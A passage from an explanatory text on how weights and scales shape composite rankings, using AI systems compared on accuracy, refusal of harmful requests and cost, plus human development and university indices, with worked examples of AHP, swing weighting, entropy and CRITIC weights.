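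Averaging grades is a common breach of Stevens's rules. The 0-to-5 grades for investment-banking tasks in the previous section are strictly ordinal, unless the step from 2 to 3 is worth as much as the step from 4 to 5. Stevens did not want to ban such averages, because they often lead to useful results, but he advised caution about the conclusions. Velleman and Wilkinson go further in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, objecting to the use of his scale types to decide which statistics a software package should offer. A reasonable compromise is to average the grades, then check whether the ranking holds when some of the steps are made larger or smaller.

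### A choice of scale is also a choice of weights

Switching from observed min-max scaling to division by the best value raises A's lead over B from 0.067 to 0.214, with every weight still at one third. The differences between A and B in each column show where the increase comes from.

| A's scaled value minus B's | Accuracy | Refusals | Cost | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed min-max | +0.400 | −0.600 | +0.400 | +0.067 |
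| Division by the best | +0.133 | −0.158 | +0.667 | +0.214 |

Under min-max, all three columns run from 0 to 1. Under division by the best, cost runs from 0.167 to 1, but refusals, where B has its advantage, run only from 0.737 to 1, the narrowest range of the three. If a publisher gives these columns "equal weights", the relative gaps between systems' combined scores are the same as if each column were stretched to run from 0 to 1 and then weighted at about 23% for accuracy, 18% for refusals and 58% for cost.

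If a method subtracts a constant from each raw metric and divides by a number s, one unit of the metric adds w/s to the composite score, where w is the nominal weight. Halving s therefore has the same effect on the ranking as doubling w, so a reader can learn little about the trade-offs from the weights alone. In the baseline, 25 points of refusals counted as much as 30 points of accuracy because those are the two metrics' values of s. With goalposts of 0% and 100% for both metrics, a point of refusals counts as much as a point of accuracy.

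### How a losing system can change the winner

Suppose we add a fourth system, D, which has an accuracy of 40%, refuses 80% of harmful requests and costs $2.20 per task. B dominates D, so no buyer with these criteria would choose D. But D has the lowest accuracy and the highest cost, so adding it widens the ranges of both criteria. Accuracy now runs from 40% to 90%, and cost from $2.20 to $0.20.

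| System | Accuracy | Refusals | Cost | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50/50 = 1 | 0/25 = 0 | 2.00/2.00 = 1 | 0.667 |
| B | 38/50 = 0.76 | 15/25 = 0.6 | 1.60/2.00 = 0.8 | 0.720 |
| C | 20/50 = 0.4 | 25/25 = 1 | 1.00/2.00 = 0.5 | 0.633 |
| D | 0/50 = 0 | 10/25 = 0.4 | 0/2.00 = 0 | 0.133 |

B now ranks above A although neither system has changed, which is called a rank reversal. A's advantage over B has fallen from 0.4 to 0.24 on accuracy and from 0.4 to 0.2 on cost, while B's advantage on refusals is still 0.6.

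The ranking reverses because the weights stay equal after the ranges change. With D present, 25 points of refusals count as much as 50 points of accuracy or $2.00, instead of 30 points or $1.00. To keep the original trade-offs, an evaluator would have to change the weights to about 0.357 for accuracy, 0.214 for refusals and 0.429 for cost. A would then rank first again, with a score of 0.786 to B's 0.743.

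Removing dominated systems before scaling would exclude D, but this would not always solve the problem. If D refused 96% of harmful requests instead of 80%, no other system would dominate it, and B would still outscore A by 0.712 to 0.667.

The other methods react to the original D in different ways:

| Method | A's lead over B without D | A's lead over B with D |
|---|---|---|
| Observed min-max | 0.067 | −0.053 |
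| Fixed goalposts | 0.057 | 0.057 |
| z-score | 0.162 | −0.166 |
| Division by the best | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| Vector normalisation | 0.094 | 0.050 |
| Ranks | 0.167 | 0 |

*On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP* (2025) recommends dividing by the maximum, along with using fixed reference values, as a scaling that does not depend on which alternatives are present. Adding D leaves the scaling unchanged because D leads on no metric, but adding a system with a new best value changes it. If a system entered at half a cent per task and led on nothing else, dividing by the best value would give A 0.587 and B 0.590, putting B ahead, because both would then score almost nothing on cost. Using ranks instead ties A and B here, but rules that count ranks like votes can also produce rank reversals.

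Opricovic and Tzeng consider such effects logical if the ranking is a competition. A prize goes to the best of those who entered, and the entrants may be the only evidence of what is possible. *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP* likewise holds that a reversal is not in itself a sign of a flawed method. The defence is weaker for someone choosing between A and B, because adding D does not change either system's accuracy, safety or cost. Many people read a public leaderboard to make that kind of choice, and they may see two systems swap places only because another was added.

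### What fixed goalposts cost

With fixed goalposts, A's score doesn't depend on B, C or D, so adding or removing a system can't reverse the order of the others. But somebody has to choose the goalposts, and the choice can decide the winner. With goalposts of 0% and 100% for refusals, A beats B by 0.833 to 0.777. An evaluator might reasonably call 60% the worst acceptable refusal rate and set the lower goalpost there. A's scaled refusals then fall to 0.25 and B's to 0.625, and B wins by 0.702 to 0.683.

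Even in long-established indices, the endpoints of a scale can be hard to justify. UNDP stops counting income at $75,000 per head. According to the blog post *HDRO removes Kahnemann & Deaton reference after facing criticism* (2024), it used to cite a paper by Kahneman and Deaton as evidence that income above this limit brings virtually no gain in wellbeing. But that paper's title begins "High income improves evaluation of life". UNDP dropped the reference but kept the limit. It now says that income above the maximum should not directly raise a country's score, which explains what a cap does but not why it is set at $75,000.

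Values can also fall outside the goalposts. D's cost of $2.20 is beyond the $2.00 end and would score −0.1. Clipping the score to 0 keeps it on the scale but gives D the same cost score as a system that costs $9.00. Nine countries had incomes above UNDP's limit in 2023, so they all received the same score on the income part of the index. A builder can instead leave such values unclipped, but then one exceptional result can raise or lower an average without limit.

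AI systems improve quickly, so the ends of the scale also go out of date. *RouterArena* sets the ends of its cost scale at the prices of the cheapest and most expensive models on the market, and recalculates every score if a model falls outside them. Recalculating needs no new tests, but it can change the ranking, as adding D did. The OECD describes a compromise in which the builder keeps the minimum and maximum of a base year and lets later values exceed 1. Scores then stay comparable from year to year until the builder changes the minimum or maximum. At that point the builder has to recompute the old scores on the new scale, or an unchanged system will appear to have got worse.

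## Setting weights from people's judgement

After fixing the scales, an evaluator still has to choose the weights. In a weighted sum, they determine the trade-off rates between metrics. Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, defines a value trade-off as the gain on one objective that compensates for a lesser achievement on another. One unit of a metric adds its weight w, divided by the range s of its scale, to the composite score, so one point of refusals is worth

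(w₂/s₂) / (w₁/s₁)

points of accuracy, where 1 stands for accuracy and 2 for refusals. In the baseline the weights are equal and cancel, which leaves 30/25 = 1.2 points. The same calculation for cost gives $1.00/25, or 4 cents per task.

If a buyer says that safety matters twice as much as accuracy or cost, the obvious weights are 0.5 for refusals and 0.25 each for accuracy and cost. The effect of these weights depends on how each metric is scaled.

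| Scale | One point of refusals is worth | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (observed min-max) | 2.4 points of accuracy, or 8 cents | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0.500 |
| Goalposts of 0–100% and $2.00–$0 | 2 points of accuracy, or 4 cents | 0.800 | 0.795 | 0.725 |

B wins on one scale and A on the other, so "twice as much" doesn't determine which is better until somebody states the ranges. Morton (2017), in *Multiattribute value elicitation*, compares weights to exchange rates between currencies. In Morton's view, whether money or lives matter more is an ill-formed question, though people will answer it. A well-formed question would be how much to pay for a safety feature that saves a given number of lives.

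Some methods do use weights to express importance. If a method only counts the metrics on which one system beats another, as in a vote, the size of each gap makes no difference. Calling refusals "twice as important" as another metric then means giving them two votes instead of one. The OECD reserves the term "importance coefficients" for weights of this kind.

### Dividing a hundred points

In budget allocation, each member of a panel divides 100 points among the metrics, and the analyst averages the results. The panel can repeat the exercise until its members converge. The OECD values the method's speed and transparency but expects inconsistent answers with more than about ten metrics. It also warns that experts may give points to whatever they think governments have neglected, in which case the weights measure urgency rather than importance. It prefers panelists with broad knowledge of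 the subject, such as biodiversity experts rather than ornithologists for a biodiversity index.

The meaning of the points depends on whether people are asked how important each criterion is in general or how much the difference between the options matters. *Multi-criteria analysis*, a UK government manual from 2009, gives the example of a family choosing a toaster. The father cares most about even toasting, but his daughter points out that every toaster on their shortlist toasts evenly, so the remaining difference hardly matters. The family gives 15 points to evenness and 30 to the £12 range in prices. If they had divided the points by general importance, evenness might well have received the most, and a difference they would hardly notice could have decided the purchase.

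### Swing weighting

Swing weighting builds the daughter's point into the procedure. A swing is an improvement from the worst value on a scale to the best. In the running example, an analyst could proceed as follows:

1. Describe an imaginary system with the worst value in every column: 60% accuracy, 70% refusals and $1.20 per task.
2. Ask which single column the buyer would most like to raise to its best value. Suppose the buyer picks refusals, from 70% to 95%. That swing gets 100 points.
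3. Ask how much each other swing is worth by comparison. Suppose the buyer gives 60 points to raising accuracy from 60% to 90%, and 40 to cutting the cost from $1.20 to $0.20.
4. Divide by the total of 200. The weights are 0.5 for refusals, 0.3 for accuracy and 0.2 for cost.

B then wins with 0.6, and A and C both score 0.5. These weights imply that one point of refusals is worth two points of accuracy or 10 cents per task. The analyst should read those rates back to the buyer, who may find 10 cents absurd and revise the answers.

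The weights are valid only for these ranges. If a floor of 75% on refusals removes A, the ranges shrink to 10 points of refusals, 18 points of accuracy and $0.60. At the same trade-off rates, the swings are now worth 40, 36 and 24 points, so the weight on refusals falls from 0.5 to 0.4 although the buyer's values have not changed. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), a guide for UK officials, gives the example that safety deserves a low weight in choosing a car if all the cars on the list are about equally safe.

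Trade-off weighting looks for a tie between two options instead of asking the "how much" question. Suppose two systems cost the same, but one has 60% accuracy and 95% refusals and the other has 90% accuracy and 70% refusals. The buyer prefers the first. The analyst lowers the first system's refusal rate until the buyer has no preference. If that happens at 85%, then 15 points of refusals are worth 30 points of accuracy, which agrees with the swing weights above. The calculation assumes that every point of refusals is worth the same. If that is false, the analyst has to establish a value curve for refusals before using the answer.

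### People adjust too little

When a metric's range doubles, its weight should double relative to the others, but people in experiments adjust weights by much less. *Measuring value tradeoffs* (Baron, 2000) reports a study of hypothetical car safety devices in which people would pay only about 20% more for a reduction in injury risk that was three times as large (12 in 100,000 rather than 4 in 100,000).

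von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, also found smaller adjustments than the theory requires. Their index of range sensitivity is 1 for a full adjustment and 0 for none. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, gives their average as 0.34. Fischer (1995) compared three ways of asking, and by Monat's account the index was 0.12 for direct questions about importance, 0.62 for swing weights, and between 0.63 and 0.78 for trade-offs. Swing weighting reduces the problem considerably without curing it.

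This error can put the wrong option first. In Monat's example, a buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. The three cars cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. Min-max scaling stretches that $200 spread over the full scale, so the cheapest car wins with 7.0 out of 10, against 4.1 and 3.0, although both rivals match or beat it on everything except price. Monat recommends keeping importance weights but setting the ends of each scale from the buyer's wider experience, as with fixed goalposts. The weights then don't need revising each time the shortlist changes. But the buyer still has to consider the endpoints when choosing weights, because a weight that suits a price scale from $4,000 to $6,000 will not suit one from $0 to $20,000.

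Baron prefers to show people their own contradictions and let them decide which answer to change. In a study of health judgements, participants raised no serious objection to this. Such checks are needed even when the questions are about concrete amounts. In one of Baron's experiments, people's answers implied that an hour of travel was worth about $40 when the purchase was a $110 CD player and about $76 when it was a $330 television. A buyer of AI systems might likewise value a saved cent differently when a task costs ten cents than when it costs ten dollars.

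The choice of reference point can also bias the weights. In *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026) asked 336 people to weigh three attributes of an apartment. The weights shifted depending on whether the comparisons started from the most or the least important attribute. Using both as references reduced the bias. They also cite earlier experiments in which swing weighting gave too little weight to the important attributes and too much to the minor ones.

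### The analytic hierarchy process

In Thomas Saaty's analytic hierarchy process (AHP), the analyst takes the criteria two at a time and asks which is more important, and by how much, without asking about their ranges. The analyst codes the answer as 1 (equally important), 3 (moderately more), 5 (strongly), 7 (very strongly) or 9 (overwhelmingly), with even numbers for anything in between. With n criteria, this takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons.

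Suppose the buyer judges refusals to be moderately more important than accuracy and strongly more important than cost, and rates the importance of accuracy over cost between "equal" and "moderate". Each row of the matrix compares one criterion with all three, and each entry below the diagonal is the reciprocal of the matching entry above it.

| | Refusals | Accuracy | Cost | Geometric mean of the row | Weight |
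|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2.466 | 0.648 |
| Accuracy | 1/3 | 1 | 2 | 0.874 | 0.230 |
| Cost | 1/5 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.464 | 0.122 |

If the answers agreed perfectly, every entry would be the ratio of two weights, and multiplying the matrix M by the column of weights w would give exactly n × w. Real answers rarely do, so Saaty takes the principal eigenvector, which is the w that satisfies Mw = λw for the largest possible λ, and rescales it to sum to 1. Software normally does this. With a calculator, one can instead take the geometric mean of each row (here the cube root of the product of its three entries) and divide it by the sum of these means. The two methods usually give very similar weights, and identical ones with three criteria.

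For this matrix λ is 3.004. Its excess over n measures the inconsistency:

consistency ratio = ((λ − n)/(n − 1)) / R,

where R is the average value of (λ − n)/(n − 1) for matrices filled at random, about 0.58 for three criteria. The ratio here is 0.003. The usual rule of thumb is to accept anything below 0.1, though the OECD notes that 0.2 is often cited. Had the buyer called accuracy strongly more important than cost, the ratio would have been 0.117, because 3 × 5 = 15 is far from the 5 that the buyer gave for refusals against cost. The analyst would then ask the buyer to reconsider. A low ratio shows only that the answers fit together, and a buyer can be perfectly consistent about preferences that a little more thought would overturn.

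On the baseline scale these weights make C the winner, with 0.648 to B's 0.600 and A's 0.352.

### Objections to AHP

*Multi-criteria analysis* reports that people find AHP's comparisons easy, and that the redundant ones allow cross-checking. The method also works without measurements. But the manual lists several doubts that decision analysts have raised about AHP, some more serious than others.

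The scale stops at 9, so a buyer who answers 3 and then 5 cannot enter 15, the value consistent with those answers. This does little harm in the example, since entering 9 gives a consistency ratio of only 0.025. The coding of words as numbers matters more, because it has no theoretical basis. If "moderately" meant 2, "strongly" meant 3, and the answer between "equally" and "moderately" meant 1.5, the same answers from the buyer would cut the weight on refusals to 0.545, and B would win.

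A deeper objection is that the buyer states the weights before anyone has fixed the scales. In its full form, AHP also scores the systems by comparing them in pairs. With measured data, that amounts to dividing each value by its column total, after inverting the costs so that cheaper systems score higher. With the weights from the matrix, A then scores 0.354, B 0.326 and C 0.320. The same statements about importance therefore put C first on the baseline scale and last on AHP's own. Sun and colleagues note that a weight in AHP means a criterion's contribution to the overall value of an alternative, whereas in value theory it means a rate of compensation. A buyer who answers "refusals are strongly more important than cost" probably has neither meaning in mind.

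Belton and Gear reported the most famous objection in 1983. An example like theirs has three equally weighted criteria and three options, P, Q and R. Their values are in the ratios 1:9:1 on the first criterion, 9:1:1 on the second and 8:9:1 on the third. After division by the column totals, Q leads with 0.470 to P's 0.451. If S, an exact copy of Q, is added, P moves ahead with 0.365, while Q and S get 0.289 each. The copy nearly halves Q's share on the first criterion, where Q is strong, but only slightly reduces P's share on the second. The weights should have changed to compensate, but they stayed equal.

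In a 1984 reply, Saaty and Luis Vargas defended such reversals as legitimate, arguing that a copy makes Q's strengths less rare and that people sometimes value a thing less when it is common. This is a reasonable account of how people choose a hat for a party, but it does not describe buying software well. Later versions of AHP offer an "ideal mode" that divides each column by its best value. In this mode, Q stays ahead of P by 0.704 to 0.667 whether or not S is present. However, reversals can still occur when a new option sets a new best value, as the previous section showed. *TOPSIS-RAD* (Costa, Lima and colleagues, 2026) cites a recent survey in which rank reversal remains an active concern across several widely used methods.

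### Asking fewer questions

The number of comparisons in AHP grows quickly, from 3 for three criteria to 36 for nine. The best-worst method, which Jafar Rezaei proposed in 2015, needs only 15 for nine criteria. The buyer names the most and least important criteria, then compares the most important with each of the others, and each of the others with the least important. An optimisation then finds the weights whose ratios best match these comparisons. In *Systematic benchmarking of quantum computers*, Lorenz, Monz and colleagues (2025) list the method among those for combining benchmark results, and say it reduces the decision maker's work and improves consistency.

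Rank-order centroid weights need no ratios at all. The buyer only ranks the swings, and the formula takes the centre of all the sets of weights that fit the ranking. With n criteria, the one in place j gets

wⱼ = (1/n) × (1/j + 1/(j + 1) + … + 1/n).

For three criteria, the weights are 0.611, 0.278 and 0.111. *Multi-criteria analysis* cites simulations in which this shortcut found the best option 75 to 85% of the time. When it missed, the average loss was only 2% of the score. The shortcut is better suited to drawing up a shortlist than to making a close final choice.

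The running example is a close choice. In every row below except the first, the buyer puts refusals first, accuracy second and cost last.

| Source of the weights | Weight on refusals | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.600 | 0.333 |
| Swing weighting | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0.500 |
| Rank-order centroid | 0.611 | 0.389 | 0.600 | 0.611 |
| AHP | 0.648 | 0.352 | 0.600 | 0.648 |

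If a buyer only ranks refusals first, their weight can be anything from one third upwards, and any of the three systems can still score highest. The buyer also has to decide how much weight refusals should get, which is harder than ranking them.

### The case for equal weights

Equal weights take no effort to obtain, anyone can understand them, and a publisher who uses them can't be accused of tuning the weights to favour a particular system. Robyn Dawes argued in 1979 that equal weights on standardised predictors often forecast an outcome about as well as fitted ones. But that result applies only when there is an outcome to forecast and the predictors mostly agree. Neither condition holds for a buyer choosing between A and B, because the metrics conflict and no later event will reveal the correct weight on refusals.

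The argument against equal weights is that nobody has examined the trade-off rates they imply. The baseline's rate of 4 cents per point of refusals comes only from the spread of three systems' prices and refusal rates. The OECD shows how much the choice of weights can change rankings, using an index of countries' technological achievement with eight indicators. South Korea ranks fifth with equal weights, fourth with budget allocation and second with AHP, which put 46% of the weight on technology exports and university enrolment. The Netherlands falls from sixth to eleventh, while Finland ranks first with all three methods.

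Equal weights are defensible when the publisher has examined those trade-offs and accepts them, or when other weights hardly change the ranking.

### Whose judgement counts

For a private purchase, the buyer can set the weights, but public decisions are harder. The OECD would let experts weight the indicators within a field such as the environment, but leave the balance between economic, social and environmental questions to ordinary voters. Morton suggests a similar division for research projects, with scientists scoring the projects and representatives of the people affected setting the weights. An AI evaluation could divide the judgements in the same way. Security specialists know best how much harm a given kind of compliance does, but they have no special authority to decide how much accuracy users should give up to prevent it.

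*Multi-criteria analysis* describes a procedure for groups. Everyone writes down a weight for a swing before any discussion, which keeps the most senior person from setting everyone else's answer. The group looks at the spread of weights, the people who gave the highest and lowest explain their reasons, and everyone discusses them. The decision maker or a few participants with a broad view then set the final weight.

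Some disagreements remain after discussion. For example, the photograph firm and the teenagers' helpline from the first section give refusals weights of 0.1 and 0.7 respectively. We assume each splits the remaining weight equally between accuracy and cost.

| | Weight on refusals | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph firm | 0.100 | 0.900 | 0.600 | 0.100 |
| Helpline | 0.700 | 0.300 | 0.600 | 0.700 |
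| Average of the weights | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.400 |
| Average of the scores | – | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.400 |
| Geometric mean of the weights, rescaled | 0.337 | 0.663 | 0.600 | 0.337 |

Averaging the weights gives the same result as averaging the scores. This always holds for a weighted sum on a common scale, but it can fail with other formulas or if each party uses its own scale. The result also depends on the kind of average. AHP practitioners combine several people's comparisons with geometric means, which here breaks the tie in favour of A. The geometric mean of two unequal numbers is closer to the smaller one, so it favours the firm's low weight on refusals.

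Averaging makes sense if the firm and the helpline must share one system. If each will buy its own, an average serves neither, and a publisher does better to print a separate score for each kind of user. It also helps to check whether the disagreement affects the choice. Two people with weights of 0.42 and 0.58 on refusals, for example, would both pick B. *Multi-criteria analysis* recommends carrying several sets of weights forward because people can agree on an option without agreeing on the weights. The 2024 *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* has the group record why its members disagree and test later whether the disagreement matters.

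### Asking a language model

Some developers now have a language model fill in the comparison matrix. *Transforming User-Defined Criteria into Explainable Indicators with an Integrated LLM-AHP System* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) describes a 2024 method by Lu and colleagues that treats the model as an automated expert, giving it the criteria and asking how much more important one is than another. Bang and colleagues computed their weights from data instead.

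There is little evidence on how reliable comparison matrices are when language models fill them in. Bang and colleagues warn that language models are sensitive to the wording of a prompt, and that when models grade texts, their scores cluster in the middle of the scale. If the same happened when models compared criteria, the weights would become more equal. A low consistency ratio would not be reassuring, because a model's answers can be coherent without matching anyone's preferences. Having a model answer the question about importance also doesn't make the question any better formed.

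An evaluator who wants to use a model this way can at least test it. Reversing the order of each pair or rewording the question should leave the weights roughly unchanged. Doubling the range of costs in the prompt should roughly double the weight on cost relative to the others. The most useful comparison is with swing weights from the people the decision will affect. They should answer before seeing the model's weights, because the anchoring experiments suggest that their answers would otherwise stay too close to those weights.

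## Deriving weights from data and checking their real influence

An evaluator can also compute weights from the decision matrix, without asking anyone what matters. In *Step 5*, a set of training slides from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Kovacic lists such statistical methods alongside equal weights and warns that no scheme suits every index. Most of these methods give more weight to columns in which the systems differ more. This is reasonable up to a point, because a column in which every system has the same value can't help a buyer choose. But the matrix doesn't show how much the differences matter to the buyer.

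### Entropy weights

Entropy, a quantity from information theory, measures how evenly a total is spread. Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues (2026), in *Equally Good, Yet Different*, present software for comparing machine-learning models that perform almost equally well. When a user judges the models on two metrics, the software can use entropy to set the weights. The calculation has three steps:

1. Divide each value in a column by the column's total, so that the m systems have shares p₁ to pₘ that sum to 1.
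2. Compute the column's entropy, E = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + pₘ ln pₘ) / ln m. It is 1 if all the shares are equal, and 0 if one system has the whole total.
3. Give each column a weight proportional to 1 − E.

For the original table of systems A, B and C, with cost in dollars, the steps give:

| | Accuracy | Refusals | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of A, B and C | 0.395, 0.342, 0.263 | 0.280, 0.340, 0.380 | 0.100, 0.300, 0.600 |
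| E | 0.988 | 0.993 | 0.817 |
| 1 − E | 0.012 | 0.007 | 0.183 |
| Weight | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.90 |

Cost gets about 90% of the weight because it varies most in relative terms. C costs six times as much as A, while the highest accuracy is only 1.5 times the lowest. With these weights, A scores 0.965, B 0.600 and C 0.035 on the baseline scale.

The weights depend heavily on how the evaluator records each metric. If the table records compliance with harmful requests instead of refusals, as in an earlier example, the shares become 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the same three numbers as for cost. The weight on this criterion rises from 3% to 48%, cost also gets 48%, and B wins with 0.600 to A's 0.516. If the evaluator applies the method to the baseline scale, every column contains the values 0, 0.6 and 1 in some order, so all three weights are equal and A wins again.

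Entropy weights also grow too fast as a metric's range widens. When the relative differences in a column are modest, 1 − E is roughly proportional to the square of the column's coefficient of variation (its standard deviation divided by its mean). Doubling the spread around the same mean therefore makes the weight about four times as large relative to the others. For a buyer whose trade-off rates are fixed, the weight should only double, as the previous section explained.

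### CRITIC

CRITIC, short for "criteria importance through intercriteria correlation", considers overlap between columns as well as spread. After normalisation, usually min-max, it computes for each column j

Cⱼ = σⱼ × [(1 − rⱼ₁) + (1 − rⱼ₂) + … + (1 − rⱼₙ)],

where σⱼ is the column's standard deviation and rⱼₖ is its correlation with column k. The weights are the values of C divided by their sum. A column gets a high weight if the systems differ widely on it and if it disagrees with the other columns.

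On the baseline scale, the three standard deviations are equal, so only the correlations matter. Accuracy and cost have identical scaled values, so their correlation is 1. Refusals have a correlation of −0.974 with both.

| | Sum of (1 − r) over all columns | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0 + 1.974 + 0 = 1.974 | 0.25 |
| Refusals | 1.974 + 0 + 1.974 = 3.947 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0 + 1.974 + 0 = 1.974 | 0.25 |

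B wins with 0.6, and A and C both score 0.5.

CRITIC has treated accuracy and cost as two measures of one thing. This is useful for real duplicates. If the evaluator added the duplicate refusal test from the earlier example, the two tests would split the single test's 50% weight, and the scores would not change. But accuracy and low cost are not duplicates, because a buyer benefits from each separately, even though they go together in these three systems.

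With only two criteria, the correlation cancels out. Woźnica and colleagues show that the weights then reduce to σ₁/(σ₁ + σ₂) and σ₂/(σ₁ + σ₂), which depend only on spread. They also note that the method fails if every model has the same value on one metric, because the correlation is then undefined.

Neither entropy weighting nor CRITIC distinguishes meaningful differences from noise. If a column of lottery results is added to the table, with 1 for B and 0 for the other two, CRITIC gives it 22% of the weight, slightly more than it gives accuracy or cost. Entropy weighting of the original table gives the lottery column 83%. Real metrics can have a milder form of this problem. A test with few questions produces noisy results, and noise tends to increase a column's spread and weaken its correlation with the others, both of which increase its CRITIC weight.

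### MEREC and principal components

MEREC, the "method based on the removal effects of criteria", removes one column at a time and measures how much each system's overall performance changes. It first divides the worst value in each column by the system's value if higher is better, or the system's value by the worst value if lower is better. Each system's performance is ln(1 + L), where L is the average absolute value of the logarithms of these ratios. Removing a column means leaving its logarithm out of the sum in L while still dividing by the original number of columns. A column's weight is proportional to the total change its removal causes across all systems.

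For the three systems, MEREC gives 16% of the weight to accuracy, 16% to refusals and 68% to cost, so A wins. Cost again gets most of the weight because its ratios are the largest. *Measuring performances through multiplicative functions by modifying the MEREC method* replaces the logarithmic measure with geometric and harmonic means to reduce the spread of the results. An evaluator using MEREC must therefore choose a formula for overall performance before knowing the weights.

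Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of standardised columns that varies most between systems, with the squared weights adding up to 1. It summarises columns well when they rise and fall together. The latent ability models behind some AI indices are based on a similar idea, that one hidden quality explains most of the results.

When metrics conflict, the first principal component can be useless as a score. Here it accounts for 99% of the variance, but its weights are 0.58 for accuracy, −0.57 for refusals and 0.58 for cost, so a system would lose points for refusing harmful requests. Reversing all the signs, which is equally valid mathematically, would penalise accuracy and low cost instead. A common remedy is to square these weights, which makes all three positive and almost equal but hides the conflict between refusals and the other two metrics.

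Paruolo and colleagues object that such weights do not reflect the value judgements behind an index, which makes them hard to interpret and communicate. They cite the Product Market Regulation Index, whose developers replaced principal components with a simpler, more transparent method.

### Are data-derived weights objective?

The table lists the results on the baseline scale, in order of the weight on refusals.

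| Source of the weights | Weight on refusals | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, original table | 0.03 | 0.965 | 0.600 | 0.035 |
| MEREC, original table | 0.16 | 0.838 | 0.600 | 0.162 |
| Squared principal component weights | 0.33 | 0.671 | 0.600 | 0.329 |
| Entropy, baseline scale | 0.33 | 0.667 | 0.600 | 0.333 |
| Entropy, with compliance instead of refusals | 0.48 | 0.516 | 0.600 | 0.484 |
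| CRITIC, baseline scale | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0.500 |

People often call these weights objective, and they are in the sense that anyone who repeats the calculation on the same data will get the same answer. Once a publisher has committed to a method, it can't adjust the weights to favour a particular system, though equal weights have this advantage too. But someone still has to choose the columns, the systems, the scale and the method, and in this example those choices move the weight on refusals from 3% to 50%.

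*Benchmark Health Index* illustrates that CRITIC may add little to equal weighting. The index ranks 158 AI benchmarks by how well they separate models (discrimination), how much room for improvement they leave (anti-saturation), and how widely results on them are reported for capable models (impact). The paper presents its "automated weighting mechanisms" as a way to eliminate subjective bias. CRITIC gives discrimination 32.63%, anti-saturation 35.74% and impact 31.63%, all close to a third, because the three criteria have similar spreads and only modest correlations.

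Recalculating the ranking from the published values with equal weights leaves Humanity's Last Exam first and SWE-Lancer second, while LiveCodeBench-V6 rises from sixth to fourth. Removing one of the three criteria changes the ranking much more, shifting benchmarks by an average of 11 to 16 places, and in one case by 82.

The builders also set many numbers by hand. Anti-saturation is weighted 80% on current headroom and 20% on a projection 30 days ahead. Gaps between models don't count towards discrimination if they are smaller than 2% of the observed range. Varying that threshold between 0.5% and 5% moves CRITIC's weight on discrimination between 32% and 39%. The weights therefore depend partly on human judgement, but the choice of threshold changes the ranking little, with a rank correlation of at least 0.958 with the original.

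*Benchmark Health Index* justifies CRITIC by claiming that it gives more stable rankings than equal weights. CRITIC has a small advantage when random noise is added to the scores. At the highest noise level, the rank correlation with the original ranking is 0.858 for CRITIC and 0.843 for equal weights. But when models are randomly removed from the data, equal weights do slightly better at nine of the twelve removal levels, and no difference exceeds 0.004. Even a clear advantage in stability would be weak evidence for CRITIC, since a stable ranking can still reflect priorities that no user has.

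Data-derived weights also change with the systems being compared. If a competitor cuts its price, the weight on cost changes, and A and B can swap ranks even on a scale with fixed endpoints.

CRITIC can still help identify columns that may be duplicates, and an entropy weight near zero indicates that a column's values have tiny relative differences. An evaluator with no access to users can test several data-derived sets of weights among others. If they all produce the same winner, the choice of weights may not matter much. A buyer who can answer a few questions about trade-offs should use those answers instead of data-derived weights.

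### What drives the differences in a score

Paruolo and colleagues show that a metric with a weight of 20% rarely has 20% of the influence on the result, whether the weights come from people or from data. In their example, a university dean rates staff by the plain average of three indicators: publications, teaching, and office hours with administrative work. The dean wants all three to count equally, and checks this with the squared correlation between each indicator and the final index.

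The first possible problem is unequal spread. Suppose the indicators are uncorrelated, but publications have a variance of 7 and the other two each have a variance of 1. The squared correlation with the index is then 0.778 for publications and 0.016 for each of the others, so publications have about 49 times as much influence as each of the others, despite the equal weights.

Standardising the indicators gives them all a variance of 1, but correlations can still cause trouble. Suppose teaching and office work have a correlation of 0.7, and publications are uncorrelated with both. The sum of the three indicators has a variance of 3 + 2 × 0.7 = 4.4. Its covariance is 1 with publications and 1 + 0.7 = 1.7 with each of the others. The squared correlations are therefore

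- publications: 1²/4.4 = 0.227
- teaching: 1.7²/4.4 = 0.657
- office work: 1.7²/4.4 = 0.657.

Teaching now has almost three times the influence of publications. Staff who teach well also tend to do well on office work, so each indicator increases the other's influence on the index. A researcher could reasonably complain that publications hardly matter.

Squared correlations capture only straight-line relationships. Paruolo and colleagues therefore use the correlation ratio, which Karl Pearson introduced in 1905:

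S = variance of the average index score at each value of the metric / total variance of the index.

S is the share of the variation in the index that would disappear, on average, if the metric were held fixed. It ranges from 0 to 1 and equals the squared correlation when the relationship is linear. To estimate S, the analyst plots the index against the metric, fits a smooth curve and divides the variance of the fitted values by the variance of the index. The estimate requires many alternatives, because with only three systems a flexible curve can pass through every point, which makes S equal 1 for every metric.

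If the metrics are correlated, the values of S can add up to more than 1, as they do for the dean. The last column of the next table therefore shows each value divided by the total for its index, which makes it comparable with the nominal weight. The table covers the 2009 Human Development Index, with 142 countries, and the 2008 university ranking of the *Times Higher Education Supplement*.

| Index and indicator | Nominal weight | Correlation ratio | Share of total |
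|---|---|---|---|
| Human Development Index: life expectancy | 33% | 0.80 | 25% |
| Human Development Index: adult literacy | 22% | 0.78 | 24% |
| Human Development Index: school enrolment | 11% | 0.81 | 25% |
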